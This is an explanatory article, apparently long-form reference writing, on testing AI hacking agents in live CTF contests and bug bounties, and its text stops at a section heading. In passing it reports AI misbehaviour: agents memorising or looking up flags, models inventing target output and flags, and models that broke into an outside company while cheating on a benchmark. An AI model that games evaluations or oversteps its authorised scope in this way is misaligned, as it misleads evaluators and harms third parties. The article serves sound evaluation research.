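# AI agents in live bug-bounty programmes and human capture-the-flag contests

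## Bug bounties, hacking contests and the case for testing AI in them

A bug-bounty programme is an organisation's standing offer to pay outsiders who follow its rules and report security flaws in its products. A capture-the-flag contest, or CTF, is a hacking competition in which players solve challenges to reveal secret strings, called flags, which they submit for points. Both were originally meant for human participants. Since 2025, AI developers, security companies and researchers have entered autonomous hacking systems in them. Some wanted prize money or publicity, while others wanted to measure what AI can do, because fixed sets of test problems, the usual way to gauge a model's hacking ability, no longer work well for the strongest models.

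### How the contests and programmes work

Most CTFs follow the Jeopardy style, named after the television quiz, in which teams work separately on a board of independent challenges. The usual categories are web (attacking a website), cryptography, reverse engineering (working out what a compiled program does without its source code), binary exploitation (making a program run the attacker's instructions) and forensics (recovering data from files or network recordings). A beginner's web challenge might be a small shop site whose login form passes whatever a visitor types straight to the database. A player who types a fragment of database code instead of a password gets into the administrator's page, finds the flag there and pastes it into the scoreboard, which checks it automatically.

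Harder challenges are worth more points. Many organisers lower a challenge's value as more teams solve it, starting from, say, 500 points. A contest commonly lasts a day or two. If two teams finish with the same score, the one that reached it first ranks higher. This tie-break matters most at the top of the table, where several teams may solve every challenge.

In an attack-and-defence CTF, each team runs its own copy of the same services, defends it and attacks the other teams' copies. The organisers' software plants new flags in every copy at short intervals and checks that the services still work, so teams can't defend themselves by switching everything off. A team that finds a flaw can exploit it against its rivals and patch it in its own copy. Players also face opponents who react to what they do, unlike the challenges in a Jeopardy-style CTF, which stay the same.

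In a bug bounty, an organisation publishes a scope, which lists the sites and applications that outsiders may test, and a table of rewards by severity. There is no flag to find and usually no time limit. A hunter who finds a flaw sends a report with the steps to reproduce it. Staff at the organisation, or at a platform such as HackerOne, which hosts programmes for many clients, then triage the report, which means checking whether it is real, new and in scope. They repeat the hunter's steps and close the report if nothing harmful happens. If somebody else reported the flaw first, they mark the report as a duplicate, and the later finder normally gets nothing. If they accept the report, they give it a severity rating, which determines the payment. A vulnerability disclosure programme (VDP) works in much the same way but usually pays nothing. Platforms also rank hunters by points for valid reports,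 but a high rank does not necessarily mean high earnings.

Someone has to spend time checking each wrong bug report, whereas a contest scoreboard rejects wrong flags automatically. This difference matters a good deal once software can write hundreds of reports.

### Agents, and how testers score them

An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools and acts on what they return. On the shop site above, the model writes a command to fetch the login page, a program runs the command and returns the page as text, and the model uses that text to choose its next command. The software around the model, called the harness, provides the tools, memory, instructions and a way to submit answers. Small changes to the harness affect the score. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, ran Claude Mythos 5.1 on ExploitBench, a benchmark of 41 past bugs in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine,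 where each bug has 16 steps towards full control. The model averaged 11.80 steps in a plain harness and 12.61 in one that sent it a message to keep trying whenever it stopped early, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026).

Elicitation means getting the best performance a model is capable of through prompts, tools and harness design. Performance also depends on the computing budget. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on two simulated networks. Each doubling of the computing budget produced about the same further progress, and the institute saw no plateau. In other work, AISI caps each task at 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) to keep results comparable over time.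 It acknowledges that the cap understates what frontier models can do, so a poor score can result from a small computing budget as well as from a weak agent.

Testers often give an agent several tries. Pass@k is the share of tasks solved in at least one of k attempts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model scored 99.2% at pass@4 on SRE-Bench, a reverse-engineering test. Its single-attempt score was 88.0%, according to OpenAI's results as reproduced in noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. The gap can be much larger. If an agent solves a given task one time in four, and the attempts are independent, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is 1 − (3/4)^k, which is 68% for four attempts and 97% for twelve. In June 2026 the newsletter The Aggregate Digest listed OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 96.3% at pass@12 on the company's professional-level CTF tasks, a score that is compatible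 with frequent failure on single attempts.

Those tasks form a static benchmark, a fixed and often public set that testers reuse for each new model. Benchmark builders have taken most of their CTF tasks from old contests. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (2026), a survey of automated penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system), traces three well-known sets, InterCode-CTF, NYU CTF Bench and Cybench, to past competitions. Players often publish their solutions afterwards, and model developers train on text from the web. The result is contamination, the presence of a test's tasks or solutions in a model's training data. The survey describes one symptom, which the developers of EnIGMA, an earlier agent, called soliloquising. The model writes out an entire session without interacting with the target, makes up the target's replies, and finishes with a flag it memorised in training.

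Solution lookup is when an agent finds a published answer during the test, for example by web search. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) cites an experiment in which adding web search raised an agent's score from 12.59% to 24.07%, and several of the flags it submitted came from public solutions. Removing network access is at best a partial remedy. Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) describes how, in July 2026, OpenAI models broke into an outside company while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity benchmark.

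### Why fixed tests stopped separating the best models

Even without cheating or leaked answers, a test stops being useful for comparing models once all the strong ones get nearly everything right. Testers call this saturation, and it happened quickly. Anthropic's April *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reports a score of 100% on single attempts at Cybench, which the older Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached. By September, Anthropic had dropped another benchmark, CyberGym, for the same reason, and its Mythos 5.1 produced working exploits in 245 of 250 trials on a test built from Firefox crashes. That month, OpenAI retired its in-house CTF set and CVE-Bench, a test of attacks on known web flaws.

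The replacements have problems too. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026, scored 100% on ExploitBench even at the lowest reasoning effort tested. OpenAI suspects that contamination inflated the score. In one case, the model received the description and patch of a Chrome bug and failed to exploit it, then recalled a different, later bug from memory and used that one to take control of the program. OpenAI therefore built a second version from bugs disclosed between June and August 2026, after the model's training data ended. noze reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 39.0% on this version and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 11.5%. Contamination probably doesn't explain the whole drop from 100% to 39%, because the original score gives credit for partial progress and takes the best of several attempts, while the newer figure appears to count only full code execution.

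Benchmarks can hide a real difference between models when both score near the maximum. The research group Epoch AI attributes part of the confusion over GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026 to such benchmarks, although Mythos Preview was much better at developing exploits. In the Axios article *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*, David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, says his firm had judged public cyber benchmarks "totally saturated" by the last quarter of 2025. Armadin sells AI-driven attack testing and stands to gain from that view, but developers have themselves retired public benchmarks, which supports his claim.

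A fixed test can still separate strong models if it is hard enough. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a laboratory that tests models for their developers, compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol. On short, self-contained network-attack tasks, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% and GPT-5.6 Sol 94%. On Irregular's FrontierCyber suite, which sets security objectives on real software and devices with no planted flaw, GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Neither model solved any of the challenges in the hardest grade.

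Such a suite may not stay difficult for long. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range (a simulated computer network for practising attacks). Unlike earlier AISI ranges, it had no deliberately weak path for a model to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both models solved it in every completed run, 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 for GPT-6 Astra, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. This was the first time AISI had run the models on the range. Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50.

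The result is limited as evidence about real attacks. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) adds that the network was smaller than a typical company's, with no internet connection and no security team on duty. It also reports that an early configuration error let the models reach internal resources outside the intended boundary, though neither obtained login credentials that way. The range went from no solves to all solves within one generation of models, so keeping it private had protected it from leaked answers but had not kept it difficult. The two Astras still differ in time and cost, with a median of 15.4 hours and $168 for the newer model and 42.6 hours and $429 for the older.

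### The case for live events, and what they may cost

A live event is a contest or programme in progress whose challenges or targets have no published solution when the agent attempts them. Its main attraction is novelty. *CTFusion* (2026) proposes a framework that connects agents to CTFs while they are running, and argues that unreleased challenges rule out both contamination and solution lookup. Studies that gave agents unpublished challenges have found lower scores than on old ones. However, a new challenge may still reuse a familiar technique.

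Live events also allow agents to be compared with humans. A rank among several hundred teams seems to show how an agent compares with a good student or a professional, which a score of 100% on Cybench does not, but the percentile depends on which teams are counted. For example, if an agent finishes 50th among 1,000 registered teams, and only 400 were active, meaning they solved at least one challenge, it is in the top 5% of registered teams but the top 12.5% of active ones. The strongest human teams may also not have competed.

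Contests also have a time limit, so an agent must choose what to attempt and when to give up, as a working attacker or defender must. The limit also rewards speed. Software is fast, and a high place in a short contest could reflect that more than depth of skill.

Perhaps the most persuasive argument for testing AI in these settings is that outsiders judge the results. The developer of a model does not write the contest's challenges, and a company that pays bounties has a strong incentive to reject worthless reports. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that models exploit loopholes in evaluations more commonly than they did a year earlier, which makes independent checking more valuable. Developers still decide which contests to enter and which results to announce, and organisers cannot correct for that selection.

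One drawback of testing agents in contests is that each event happens only once. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) describes an evaluation in which each agent attempted the same scenario 100 times, with success rates from 25% to 85%. If the best and worst agents had made one attempt each, both would have succeeded or both would have failed about a third of the time (0.25 × 0.85 + 0.75 × 0.15 = 0.325). A contest with thirty challenges evens out some of that luck, but it doesn't correct for a harness that crashes in the first hour.

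Nobody knows beforehand how hard a new challenge is, and even specialists misjudge it. On FrontierCyber, where Irregular sorts challenges by predicted difficulty, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14% of those marked Easy and 17% of those marked Hard. Organisers can count solves afterwards, but the count depends on who played, and the players change each year. If human teams start using agents, the same rank in successive years will represent different levels of performance.

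Bug-hunting results are even harder to compare. Irregular's *FrontierCyber* argues that they depend on the choice of system, timing, tooling, the operator's setup and luck, and that nobody can reuse a flaw as a clean test once it is public. Irregular is arguing for its own benchmark, but the point about disclosure is hard to dispute.

### Three kinds of entry

Headlines about "AI hackers" cover three arrangements that support different conclusions. In the first, people build the harness and start the agent, which then looks for answers and submits them on its own. In the second, the agent does the searching, but people check its output before submission. In the third, the AI-assisted team, people work with agents, choosing what to attack, passing on hints and abandoning dead ends.

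OpenAI drew this line explicitly when it tested GPT-6 Astra on a browser and an operating system. The company explains that a person directs most agent-assisted research of this kind, so in this test the experts could supervise for safety and validate results but could not contribute knowledge or ideas. The separation was not quite complete in the browser test, where the model did the technical work but the experts spotted a problem with the setup. After the model had produced a working attack in 29 hours, they noticed that the build they had supplied lacked some of the released browser's protections. They asked the model to adapt its attack to the official version, which took another 12 hours.

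The value of such checking depends on the event. In a Jeopardy-style CTF, the scoreboard checks flags automatically, so a person who reviews them adds little. In a bug bounty, a person who discards false findings before submission makes the agent look more accurate and saves the triage staff work, and the public record shows only the reports that passed this review. XBOW reached the top of HackerOne's ranking this way, with an agent finding the flaws and staff reviewing the reports. An AI-assisted team's good result may be due mostly to its people, and only a comparison with similar people working without agents can show how much the agents added.

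## Palisade Research's two contests of March 2025

In March 2025 Palisade Research, a nonprofit that runs experiments on advanced AI systems, opened two hacking contests to AI agents and ranked the agents on the same scoreboards as human teams. It suspected that earlier evaluations had underrated the models' abilities. *Help keep AI under human control*, its appeal to donors, says Palisade's purpose is to reduce very large risks from AI agents, so Palisade had some interest in finding the models more capable than people thought.

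Petrov and Volkov (2025), in *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*, Palisade's paper on the contests, support the suspicion with two benchmarks. Meta published one of them, *CyberSecEval 2* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2024), in April 2024, and reported success rates of 5% on buffer overflows, in which an attacker sends a program more data than it has set aside room for, and 24% on harder kinds of memory corruption. Two months later Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's bug-hunting team Project Zero, described Naptime, a harness intended to make models work through code as a human security researcher does. With its tools, GPT-4 Turbo scored 100% and 76% on the same two tests, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google's Naptime Framework to Boost Vulnerability Research with AI*. Project Zero warned against reading too much into these scores. Every test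 contains a bug that the attacker reaches through the command line, whereas a researcher examining real software can't assume either.

The other benchmark is InterCode-CTF, for which Petrov and Volkov cite an original score of 40% and a later one of 92%. A Palisade team that included both of them got the higher score after five weeks of elicitation. Petrov and Volkov attribute both scores to GPT-4o and leave out their headline result of 95% to keep the comparison fair. However, the InterCode-CTF paper they cite dates from 2023, and OpenAI didn't release GPT-4o until May 2024. Some of the gain therefore probably came from a newer model, which makes the Naptime case the cleaner comparison.

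Palisade invited many teams to compete for a prize, since one team's choice of tools and prompts may hold down an AI's score and other teams should find what it misses. Petrov and Volkov call this crowdsourced elicitation, and the prize an elicitation bounty. A sponsor sets the tasks and the reward, outsiders bring whatever harness they like, and the best score becomes the estimate of what current AI can do. That estimate is still a lower bound, since a better harness may exist that nobody entered. Organisers already hold hundreds of CTFs a year, so a government agency or an AI developer would need to pay only for an AI track and some prizes.

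### AI vs. Humans

Palisade ran the first contest, AI vs. Humans, with Hack The Box, a company that hosts security training and competitions. It lasted 48 hours, from 14 to 16 March 2025, and had 20 challenges in cryptography and reverse engineering, with $7,500 in prizes. CTFtime, a site that lists such contests, gives the difficulty as "Very Easy to Medium". This was a pilot, and Palisade wanted to make entry as easy as possible for AI teams, so it used challenges that an agent could solve offline on its own machine. To set the difficulty, it tested one of its own agents, React&Plan, on older tasks in Hack The Box's style and aimed for a level at which the agent would solve about half.

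Of the 403 teams that registered, 158 solved at least one challenge. Six of those were AI teams, which ran seven agents in total because Palisade's own team ran two.

| Agent | Entered by | Harness | Solved (of 20) | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAI | Start-up | Custom, about 500 developer-hours | 19 | 20 |
| Palisade Claude Code | Palisade | Off-the-shelf coding agent with a CTF prompt | 19 | 21 |
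| FCT | Frontier AI lab | Not given | 19 | 30 |
| imperturbable | Individual | EnIGMA and Claude Code, 17 developer-hours | 19 | 33 |
| Cyagent | Researchers | Not given | 18 | 34 |
| Project S1ngularity | Individual | Not given | 14 | 65 |
| Palisade React&Plan | Palisade | In-house agent | 14 | 66 |

*AI vs Human* (2025), by the co-organiser Hack The Box, gives a slightly different count, with eight AI teams, five of which solved 19 challenges. It also reports that 19 human teams solved every challenge, so a team that missed one could place no higher than 20th. Ties went to the faster team, and only speed separated CAI from imperturbable, which finished 13 places lower.

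Teams that spent about 500 hours, spent 17 hours or used an off-the-shelf tool thus captured the same number of flags. Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues (2025) report in *CAI* that CAI, an open-source framework from the Spanish company Alias Robotics, captured its last flag 30 minutes before the next AI team did. That lead moved it up one place on the scoreboard and won it a $750 prize. The person behind imperturbable took EnIGMA, an existing research agent, and Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, and rewrote their prompts separately for cryptography and for reverse engineering. Most of the changes stopped the model from guessing a flag from the theme of a challenge, made it inspect the files before choosing a strategy, or pointed it to tools that language models handle well. Palisade just gave Claude Code a prompt about solving CTF challenges.

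These results support the argument for bounties less strongly than Palisade suggests. Outsiders did beat React&Plan, the agent Palisade developed in-house, by five challenges. But Palisade's other entry matched the best outsider, so an in-house tester could have reached the same estimate by trying a second tool. The contest was also too easy to show how much CAI's extra hours helped. React&Plan solved 70% of the challenges instead of the intended half, and four agents finished one challenge short of the maximum.

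Petrov and Volkov describe the entrants as fully autonomous, but CAI's developers call their setup mostly autonomous, with minimal human supervision. The developers also switched CAI off after three hours, during which it ranked sixth on the scoreboard. Palisade's paper does not mention the shutdown. CAI ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released in February 2025. Petrov and Volkov do not list the models behind the other entries, which makes those entries' scores hard to compare with later ones.

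No AI team solved the twentieth challenge, and it is unclear why. In an article, Hack The Box offered two guesses but stressed that it had confirmed neither. The solution may have required a player to run the program and copy data out of its memory, or the challenge's author may have scrambled the program's instructions so that a player had to reassemble them first. The first guess assumes that AI agents can read code but not run it, although agents such as Claude Code already ran commands routinely. Elsewhere in the article, Hack The Box also blames the format of the data and recommends that future agents learn to read images, which fits neither guess. At least 19 human teams solved the challenge, and CAI had only three hours to try.

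### Cyber Apocalypse

The second contest was a harder test because nobody had designed it around AI. Cyber Apocalypse is Hack The Box's large annual competition, and in 2025 it ran from 21 to 26 March. 18,369 people registered in 8,129 teams, and 3,994 teams solved at least one of the 62 challenges in 11 categories. Palisade invited the AI teams from the previous week, but only CAI and Palisade itself took part, with four agents between them.

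| Agent | Solved (of 62) | Rank | Position among registered teams | Position among active teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAI | 20 | 859 | top 10.6% | top 21.5% |
| Palisade Claude Code | 5 | 2,496 | top 30.7% | top 62.5% |
| Palisade Aider | 3 | 2,953 | top 36.3% | top 73.9% |
| Palisade React&Plan | 2 | 3,199 | top 39.4% | top 80.1% |

Petrov and Volkov blame their own harness for Palisade's low scores. About two thirds of the challenges required contact with an external machine, which they had not designed the harness to handle. Even easy challenges could require this. In *HTB Cyber Apocalypse CTF 2025*, odintheprotector (2025) explains one of them to other players, a forensics puzzle called Thorin's Amulet. The organisers supply a script containing an encoded string, which decodes to a web address. The player must then start a server for the challenge and fetch a second script from it.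 An agent that can decode the string but cannot reach the server gets no further.

Harder puzzles in unfamiliar categories must also account for part of the fall. About 21 of the 62 challenges could be done offline, and Claude Code solved at most 5 of those, after solving 19 of 20 challenges the week before.

CAI could work with external machines, but its developers again stopped it after three hours. It was then in 22nd place, with 30 of the contest's 77 flags (some challenges had more than one). Other teams kept playing for days, and CAI dropped to 859th. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues present the rise from 19 flags in the first contest to 30 in the second, over equal times, as a sign that their upgrades had worked. The comparison doesn't support that, because the first contest had only 20 flags. CAI captured 95% of the available flags in the first contest and 39% in the second, where the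 challenges were harder.

### Top 5% or top 13%

The abstract of Palisade's paper, dated 25 May 2025, puts the AI teams in the top 5% and the top 10%. The body of the paper adds a less flattering pair, the top 13% and the top 21%. Both pairs describe the same two results, and the difference lies in whom they count:

- AI vs. Humans: 20 ÷ 403 registered teams = 5.0%, and 20 ÷ 158 active teams = 12.7%.
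- Cyber Apocalypse: 859 ÷ 8,129 registered teams = 10.6%, and 859 ÷ 3,994 active teams = 21.5%.

The paper rounds both Cyber Apocalypse figures down. Registering for an online contest takes a few minutes, and many people who register never play. In AI vs. Humans, 245 teams (61% of those registered) solved nothing, as did 4,135 teams (51%) in Cyber Apocalypse. An agent that solved one challenge would have beaten all of them, so counting these teams can inflate an agent's ranking. React&Plan, for example, solved 2 of 62 challenges and finished ahead of about 60% of registered teams, but 80% of the active field finished level with it or higher.

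Counting only active teams is fairer, but it leaves out people who tried for an evening and failed, even though the agent outperformed them. The best comparison would be with every team that made a serious attempt, and the number of such teams falls somewhere between the two counts. Palisade's conclusion that the best AI "outperforms 90% humans" in Cyber Apocalypse relies on the larger count.

CAI's ranking also depends on when the scoreboard is read. *Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues, 2025), a December 2025 paper that also covers CAI's later contests, reports that CAI outperformed 99.7% of teams at its peak in Cyber Apocalypse. That figure is based on CAI's 22nd place after three hours, out of all 8,129 registered teams, including those that had not started. The same three-hour run thus put CAI ahead of 99.7%, 89% or 78% of the field. The last two figures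 are unfair to CAI in another respect, because they compare its three hours with several days of human play.

Even a carefully calculated percentile is a poor measure of how agents compare with skilled hackers if anyone could sign up, so Palisade also compared the agents with the best human teams. For AI vs. Humans, it plotted the median progress of the three leading agents against that of the ten leading human teams. The two lines stay close together throughout, according to The Decoder's *AI agents outperform human teams in hacking competitions*. Palisade had expected software to be faster and asked the human players how they had kept up. They replied that they were experienced, professional CTF players who knew the standard techniques for such problems. One had spent years on internationally ranked teams.

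That reply answers the complaint about a weak field, at least for the top of the table, but it also concedes that the puzzles were standard. If veterans solved them quickly because they had seen similar puzzles before, the agents may have done so for the same reason, having trained on years of published solutions. Petrov and Volkov did not test how much this familiarity helped the agents. Cyber Apocalypse partly addresses the objection, because its challenges were more varied and Palisade did not choose them to suit its agents. The best agent solved fewer than a third of those challenges.

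### How Palisade estimated a one-hour time horizon

The agents solved some Cyber Apocalypse challenges and failed many others, so Palisade could use the contest to estimate AI's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, at which an AI system succeeds half the time. Palisade borrowed the method from METR, a research organisation that had measured AI on software tasks.

1. For each challenge, Hack The Box measures how long participants took between first opening it, by downloading its files or starting its server, and submitting the flag. The median is the challenge's human time, t.
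2. Each challenge gets a 1 if AI solved it and a 0 if not.
3. A curve fitted to these points gives the chance of success for any human time. In METR's approach it has the form P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β), where β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.
4. When t equals h, the fraction t/h is 1 and P is exactly one half, so h is the horizon.

If β were 1, for example, an agent with a one-hour horizon would solve two thirds of half-hour challenges and one third of two-hour challenges.

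Petrov and Volkov put the horizon at about one hour of effort from a median participant. Their graph, however, takes its human times from the top 1% of teams, and The Decoder reads its 50% point as 1.3 hours. Entrants ranged from beginners to professionals, so deciding which of them count as experts is a judgement call. Palisade recalculated the horizon for different percentiles of the human field and found that it stayed within the same order of magnitude. This supports the rough scale of the estimate, but an order of magnitude is wide enough to include both twenty minutes and three hours.

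The timing method is a bigger weakness than the choice of experts. The clock starts when a player downloads the files and keeps running while they sleep, eat or work on another challenge. A team that opens every file at the start and solves the puzzles one by one will seem to spend hours on a task that needed ten minutes. CAI's developers unintentionally show how misleading such records can be. In separate tests on Hack The Box's practice platform, they compared CAI's times with the first human solve of each challenge. On one reverse-engineering puzzle graded "very easy", CAI took 19 seconds and the human time was 4 days and 19 hours, which must include time not spent on the puzzle. Palisade takes a median over many participants, which removes the effect of outliers like this one but does not correct for teams opening every file at once.

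Inflated human times make the AI look better, because the tasks it solved appear longer than they were. Other features of the data lower the estimate. CAI ran for only three hours, so it may not have had time to finish some of the long challenges marked as failures. Palisade's three agents could not properly attempt two thirds of the set. Human times also come only from people who finished, and on the hardest challenges those are the strongest players, which makes hard tasks look shorter than they would be for the average entrant. Nobody has worked out the net effect of these errors. The estimate mostly describes one agent's three-hour run in March 2025, and the abstract overstates it by saying that AI can "reliably" solve challenges of up to an hour, since the horizon is by definition the task length at which the AI fails half the time.

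### Who entered, and what the prizes bought

The second contest, Cyber Apocalypse, supports crowdsourcing more strongly than the first. CAI solved four times as many challenges as Palisade's best agent, partly because Palisade's harness had a fault that CAI's did not. A tester who relied on the in-house agents alone would have concluded that AI could solve 5 of the 62 challenges, the kind of error Palisade had set out to expose in other people's evaluations.

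Palisade also argues that bounties are cheap, since a prize pool of $7,500 was enough to produce agents that solved nearly all the challenges. That sum understates the real cost of developing the agents. CAI won $750 after roughly 500 hours of development, which comes to $1.50 an hour. Alias Robotics had plainly built its framework for other reasons, and a sponsor can't count on such work already existing. A larger prize might attract people who would build an agent for the contest itself, but neither event tested that.

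Palisade invited nine start-ups that build AI for attack testing, three research groups and two frontier AI labs to AI vs. Humans. Only one research group and one lab accepted. The lab's team was FCT, and Anthropic's *Claude is competitive with humans in (some) cyber competitions* (2025) later listed the contest among those the company had entered. CAI and the individual entrants joined without a personal invitation.

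None of the nine start-ups took part, and most did not reply. Palisade had expected them to want the publicity of beating a large share of human players. Petrov and Volkov suggest that some serve particular customers and don't need to prove themselves in public, while others get their credibility elsewhere, such as from a high bug-bounty ranking. A less charitable explanation is that a company selling an AI hacker has a lot to lose if a free coding tool finishes above it. The contests therefore did not measure the commercial systems whose developers had invested most in this kind of work, and the best AI of March 2025 may have been better than the scoreboards showed.

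## Claude's entries in seven human competitions in 2025

FCT, the team an AI lab entered in AI vs. Humans, solved 19 challenges and finished 30th. Anthropic reports the same result for Claude in one of the seven competitions Claude entered between February and June 2025. Anthropic's list of these competitions, published on 9 August, includes two in which Claude solved nothing, so the company did not report only its successes.

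According to Axios' *Anthropic pits Claude AI model against human hackers* (2025), Claude's first entry began when Keane Lucas, a researcher on Anthropic's red team, was in a hotel and noticed that PicoCTF, a large contest for school and college students, had started. He wondered whether Claude could do some of the challenges and pasted the first one word for word into the Claude chat website. After he downloaded a tool Claude needed, it solved the challenge immediately. However, Anthropic's list includes a network-defence contest a month earlier, which the company describes as a preliminary experiment.

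Anthropic gives several reasons for entering Claude in human competitions. Public contests let it compare Claude with people ranging from high-school students to professional researchers. Most last for days, so Claude has to keep working after it has used up the amount of text it can process at once. In the defence contests, human attackers adapt to whatever Claude does. Anthropic also values the new challenges and the time pressure. Its staff can try new prompts during an event but can't rebuild the system, so the result is a realistic measure of the model's abilities at the time, although it also reflects several mistakes by the staff.

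### The seven results

| Event | Date (2025) | Type | Rank | Field | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Western Regional CCDC, qualifier | 8 February | Network defence, 8 hours | 10 | 28 | Not applicable |
| PicoCTF | 7–17 March | Puzzles for students, beginner to expert | 297 | 10,460 (6,533 active) | 32 of 41 |
| AI vs. Humans (Hack The Box) | 14–16 March | Puzzles, open to all | 30 | 161 | 19 of 20 |
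| Western Regional CCDC, regional | 28 March | Network defence, 16 hours over two days | 6 | 9 | Not applicable |
| PlaidCTF | 4 April | Expert puzzles | Not given | Not given | 0 |
| DEF CON CTF qualifier | 12–14 April | Expert puzzles | Not given | Not given | 0 |
| Airbnb | 24–26 June | Puzzles, invited technology companies | 39 | About 180 | 15 of 30 |

CCDC is the Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, a contest for American student teams.

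Anthropic does not say which model played in each event. Axios reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the company's most advanced available model when Lucas entered the contests that followed PicoCTF, but this can't be true of every contest in the table. The first took place about two weeks before Anthropic released 3.7 Sonnet, and the company had released its Claude 4 models by the time of the Airbnb contest. The table therefore probably covers more than one model, so the contests alone don't explain the differences between its rows.

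Anthropic reported that Claude often placed in the top 25% of competitors. It did so in three of the seven events: PicoCTF, AI vs. Humans and Airbnb. In PicoCTF, it placed in the top 3% of registered teams and the top 4.5% of active ones. These two figures are much closer together than in Palisade's contests because most teams registered for PicoCTF solved at least one challenge.

The two contests for experts went very differently. Claude scored zero in PlaidCTF, which was an ordinary result, since about 70% of the teams that entered also solved nothing. The score is also uninformative, because a team that nearly solved five challenges gets the same zero as a team that understood none. Claude didn't always recognise that it was stuck. *Claude--Climbing a CTF Scoreboard Near You* (Lucas, 2025), the abstract of a talk at the DEF CON hacker conference, mentions that Claude made up flags for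 PlaidCTF.

### Thirteen challenges in an hour, then two in two days

The Airbnb contest was an invitation-only event for teams of up to five people from leading technology companies. Claude solved 13 of the 30 challenges within 60 minutes and climbed to fourth place, in roughly the top 2% of the field. Over the next two days it solved two more and dropped to 39th, finishing in the top 22%.

CAI also fell a long way during Cyber Apocalypse, but its developers had switched it off after three hours. Anthropic describes no such shutdown at Airbnb, so Claude's fall there is better evidence that it had run out of challenges it could solve.

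Claude's progress stopped abruptly. If it had made one attempt an hour at each of the 17 remaining challenges for another 47 hours, with an independent 5% chance of success each time, its chance of solving any given challenge would have been 1 − 0.95^47, or about 91%, and it could have expected to solve 15 or 16 of them. Either it made far fewer attempts, or its chance on most of the remaining challenges was close to zero. Anthropic doesn't report the number of attempts or the computing budget, so too little effort remains a possible explanation.

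The first hour is evidence of breadth as well as speed. Solving nearly half of a varied set of challenges takes some competence in several kinds of hacking, which a five-person team would usually divide among specialists. Those solves and two later ones put Claude ahead of about 140 teams from technology companies, though Anthropic doesn't say how many of those teams were active. Claude lacked depth, however, and extra time hardly helped it with the problems that took the human teams above it hours or days to solve.

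The scoring rules may have made Claude's fall steeper. If Airbnb's organisers lowered a challenge's value as more teams solved it, Claude would have lost some of its early points, because the challenges it solved quickly were probably the ones most teams eventually solved.

Axios describes a similar curve in a contest with 20 challenges, evidently AI vs. Humans. Claude solved 11 in its first 10 minutes and five more in the next 10, which took it to fourth place. The challenges were easier in this contest and Claude ended with 19, so the flat part of the curve was barely visible.

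### From a chat window to Kali Linux

Early in PicoCTF, a researcher pasted information about each challenge into the chat website, discussed the problem with Claude and copied the answer back. Progress was slowest during these periods. It was much faster when Anthropic gave Claude access to Kali Linux, a free operating system that comes with standard security-testing tools, where Claude could work as an agent without waiting for a person.

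Anthropic presents this as a warning that simple tests underestimate models. The mechanism is plausible, but the comparison wasn't controlled. Claude attempted different challenges with each method, and in the chat periods its pace depended on how quickly a person could copy and paste. The graph of points over time therefore can't show whether the agent was more capable or just spent less time waiting.

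For AI vs. Humans, Anthropic gave Claude tools to read the challenge files and submit flags by itself. Several copies worked on different challenges at once, and Lucas could leave them running. Within about a week, the same model family had gone from being used through chat to running unattended. PicoCTF is weaker evidence of autonomy than AI vs. Humans, even though Claude's rank there looks more impressive, because a person relayed some of the work.

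### The late start

Lucas was moving house on the day of AI vs. Humans and started Claude 32 minutes after the contest opened. Because speed broke ties, the delay lowered Claude's rank. Anthropic adjusted the results as if Claude had started on time, which moved it from 30th to 22nd of 161 teams and from fourth to first of the eight AI teams. On the adjusted timeline, Claude kept pace with the fastest human team for about the first 17 minutes.

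The adjustment gives a reasonable estimate of Claude's speed, but the adjusted rank is weaker than the actual one because it corrects only for Claude's bad luck. Some human teams doubtless lost time to sleep, work or a broken laptop. The calculation also assumes that Claude would have behaved the same way at the opening, when hundreds of people were connecting to the same platform. And Anthropic chose the correction after seeing the result, whereas the organisers' scoreboard applied the same clock to everyone.

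The new rank of 22nd also conflicts with Palisade's paper, in which CAI came 20th and Palisade's Claude Code 21st. A team in 22nd place would have finished behind both, so it couldn't have been the first AI team. Anthropic thanks Palisade for the data but counts more teams than Palisade does, and it doesn't reconcile the two rankings. The conflict doesn't affect Claude's total of 19 solved challenges, which is the more reliable result.

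### Defending a network for sixteen hours

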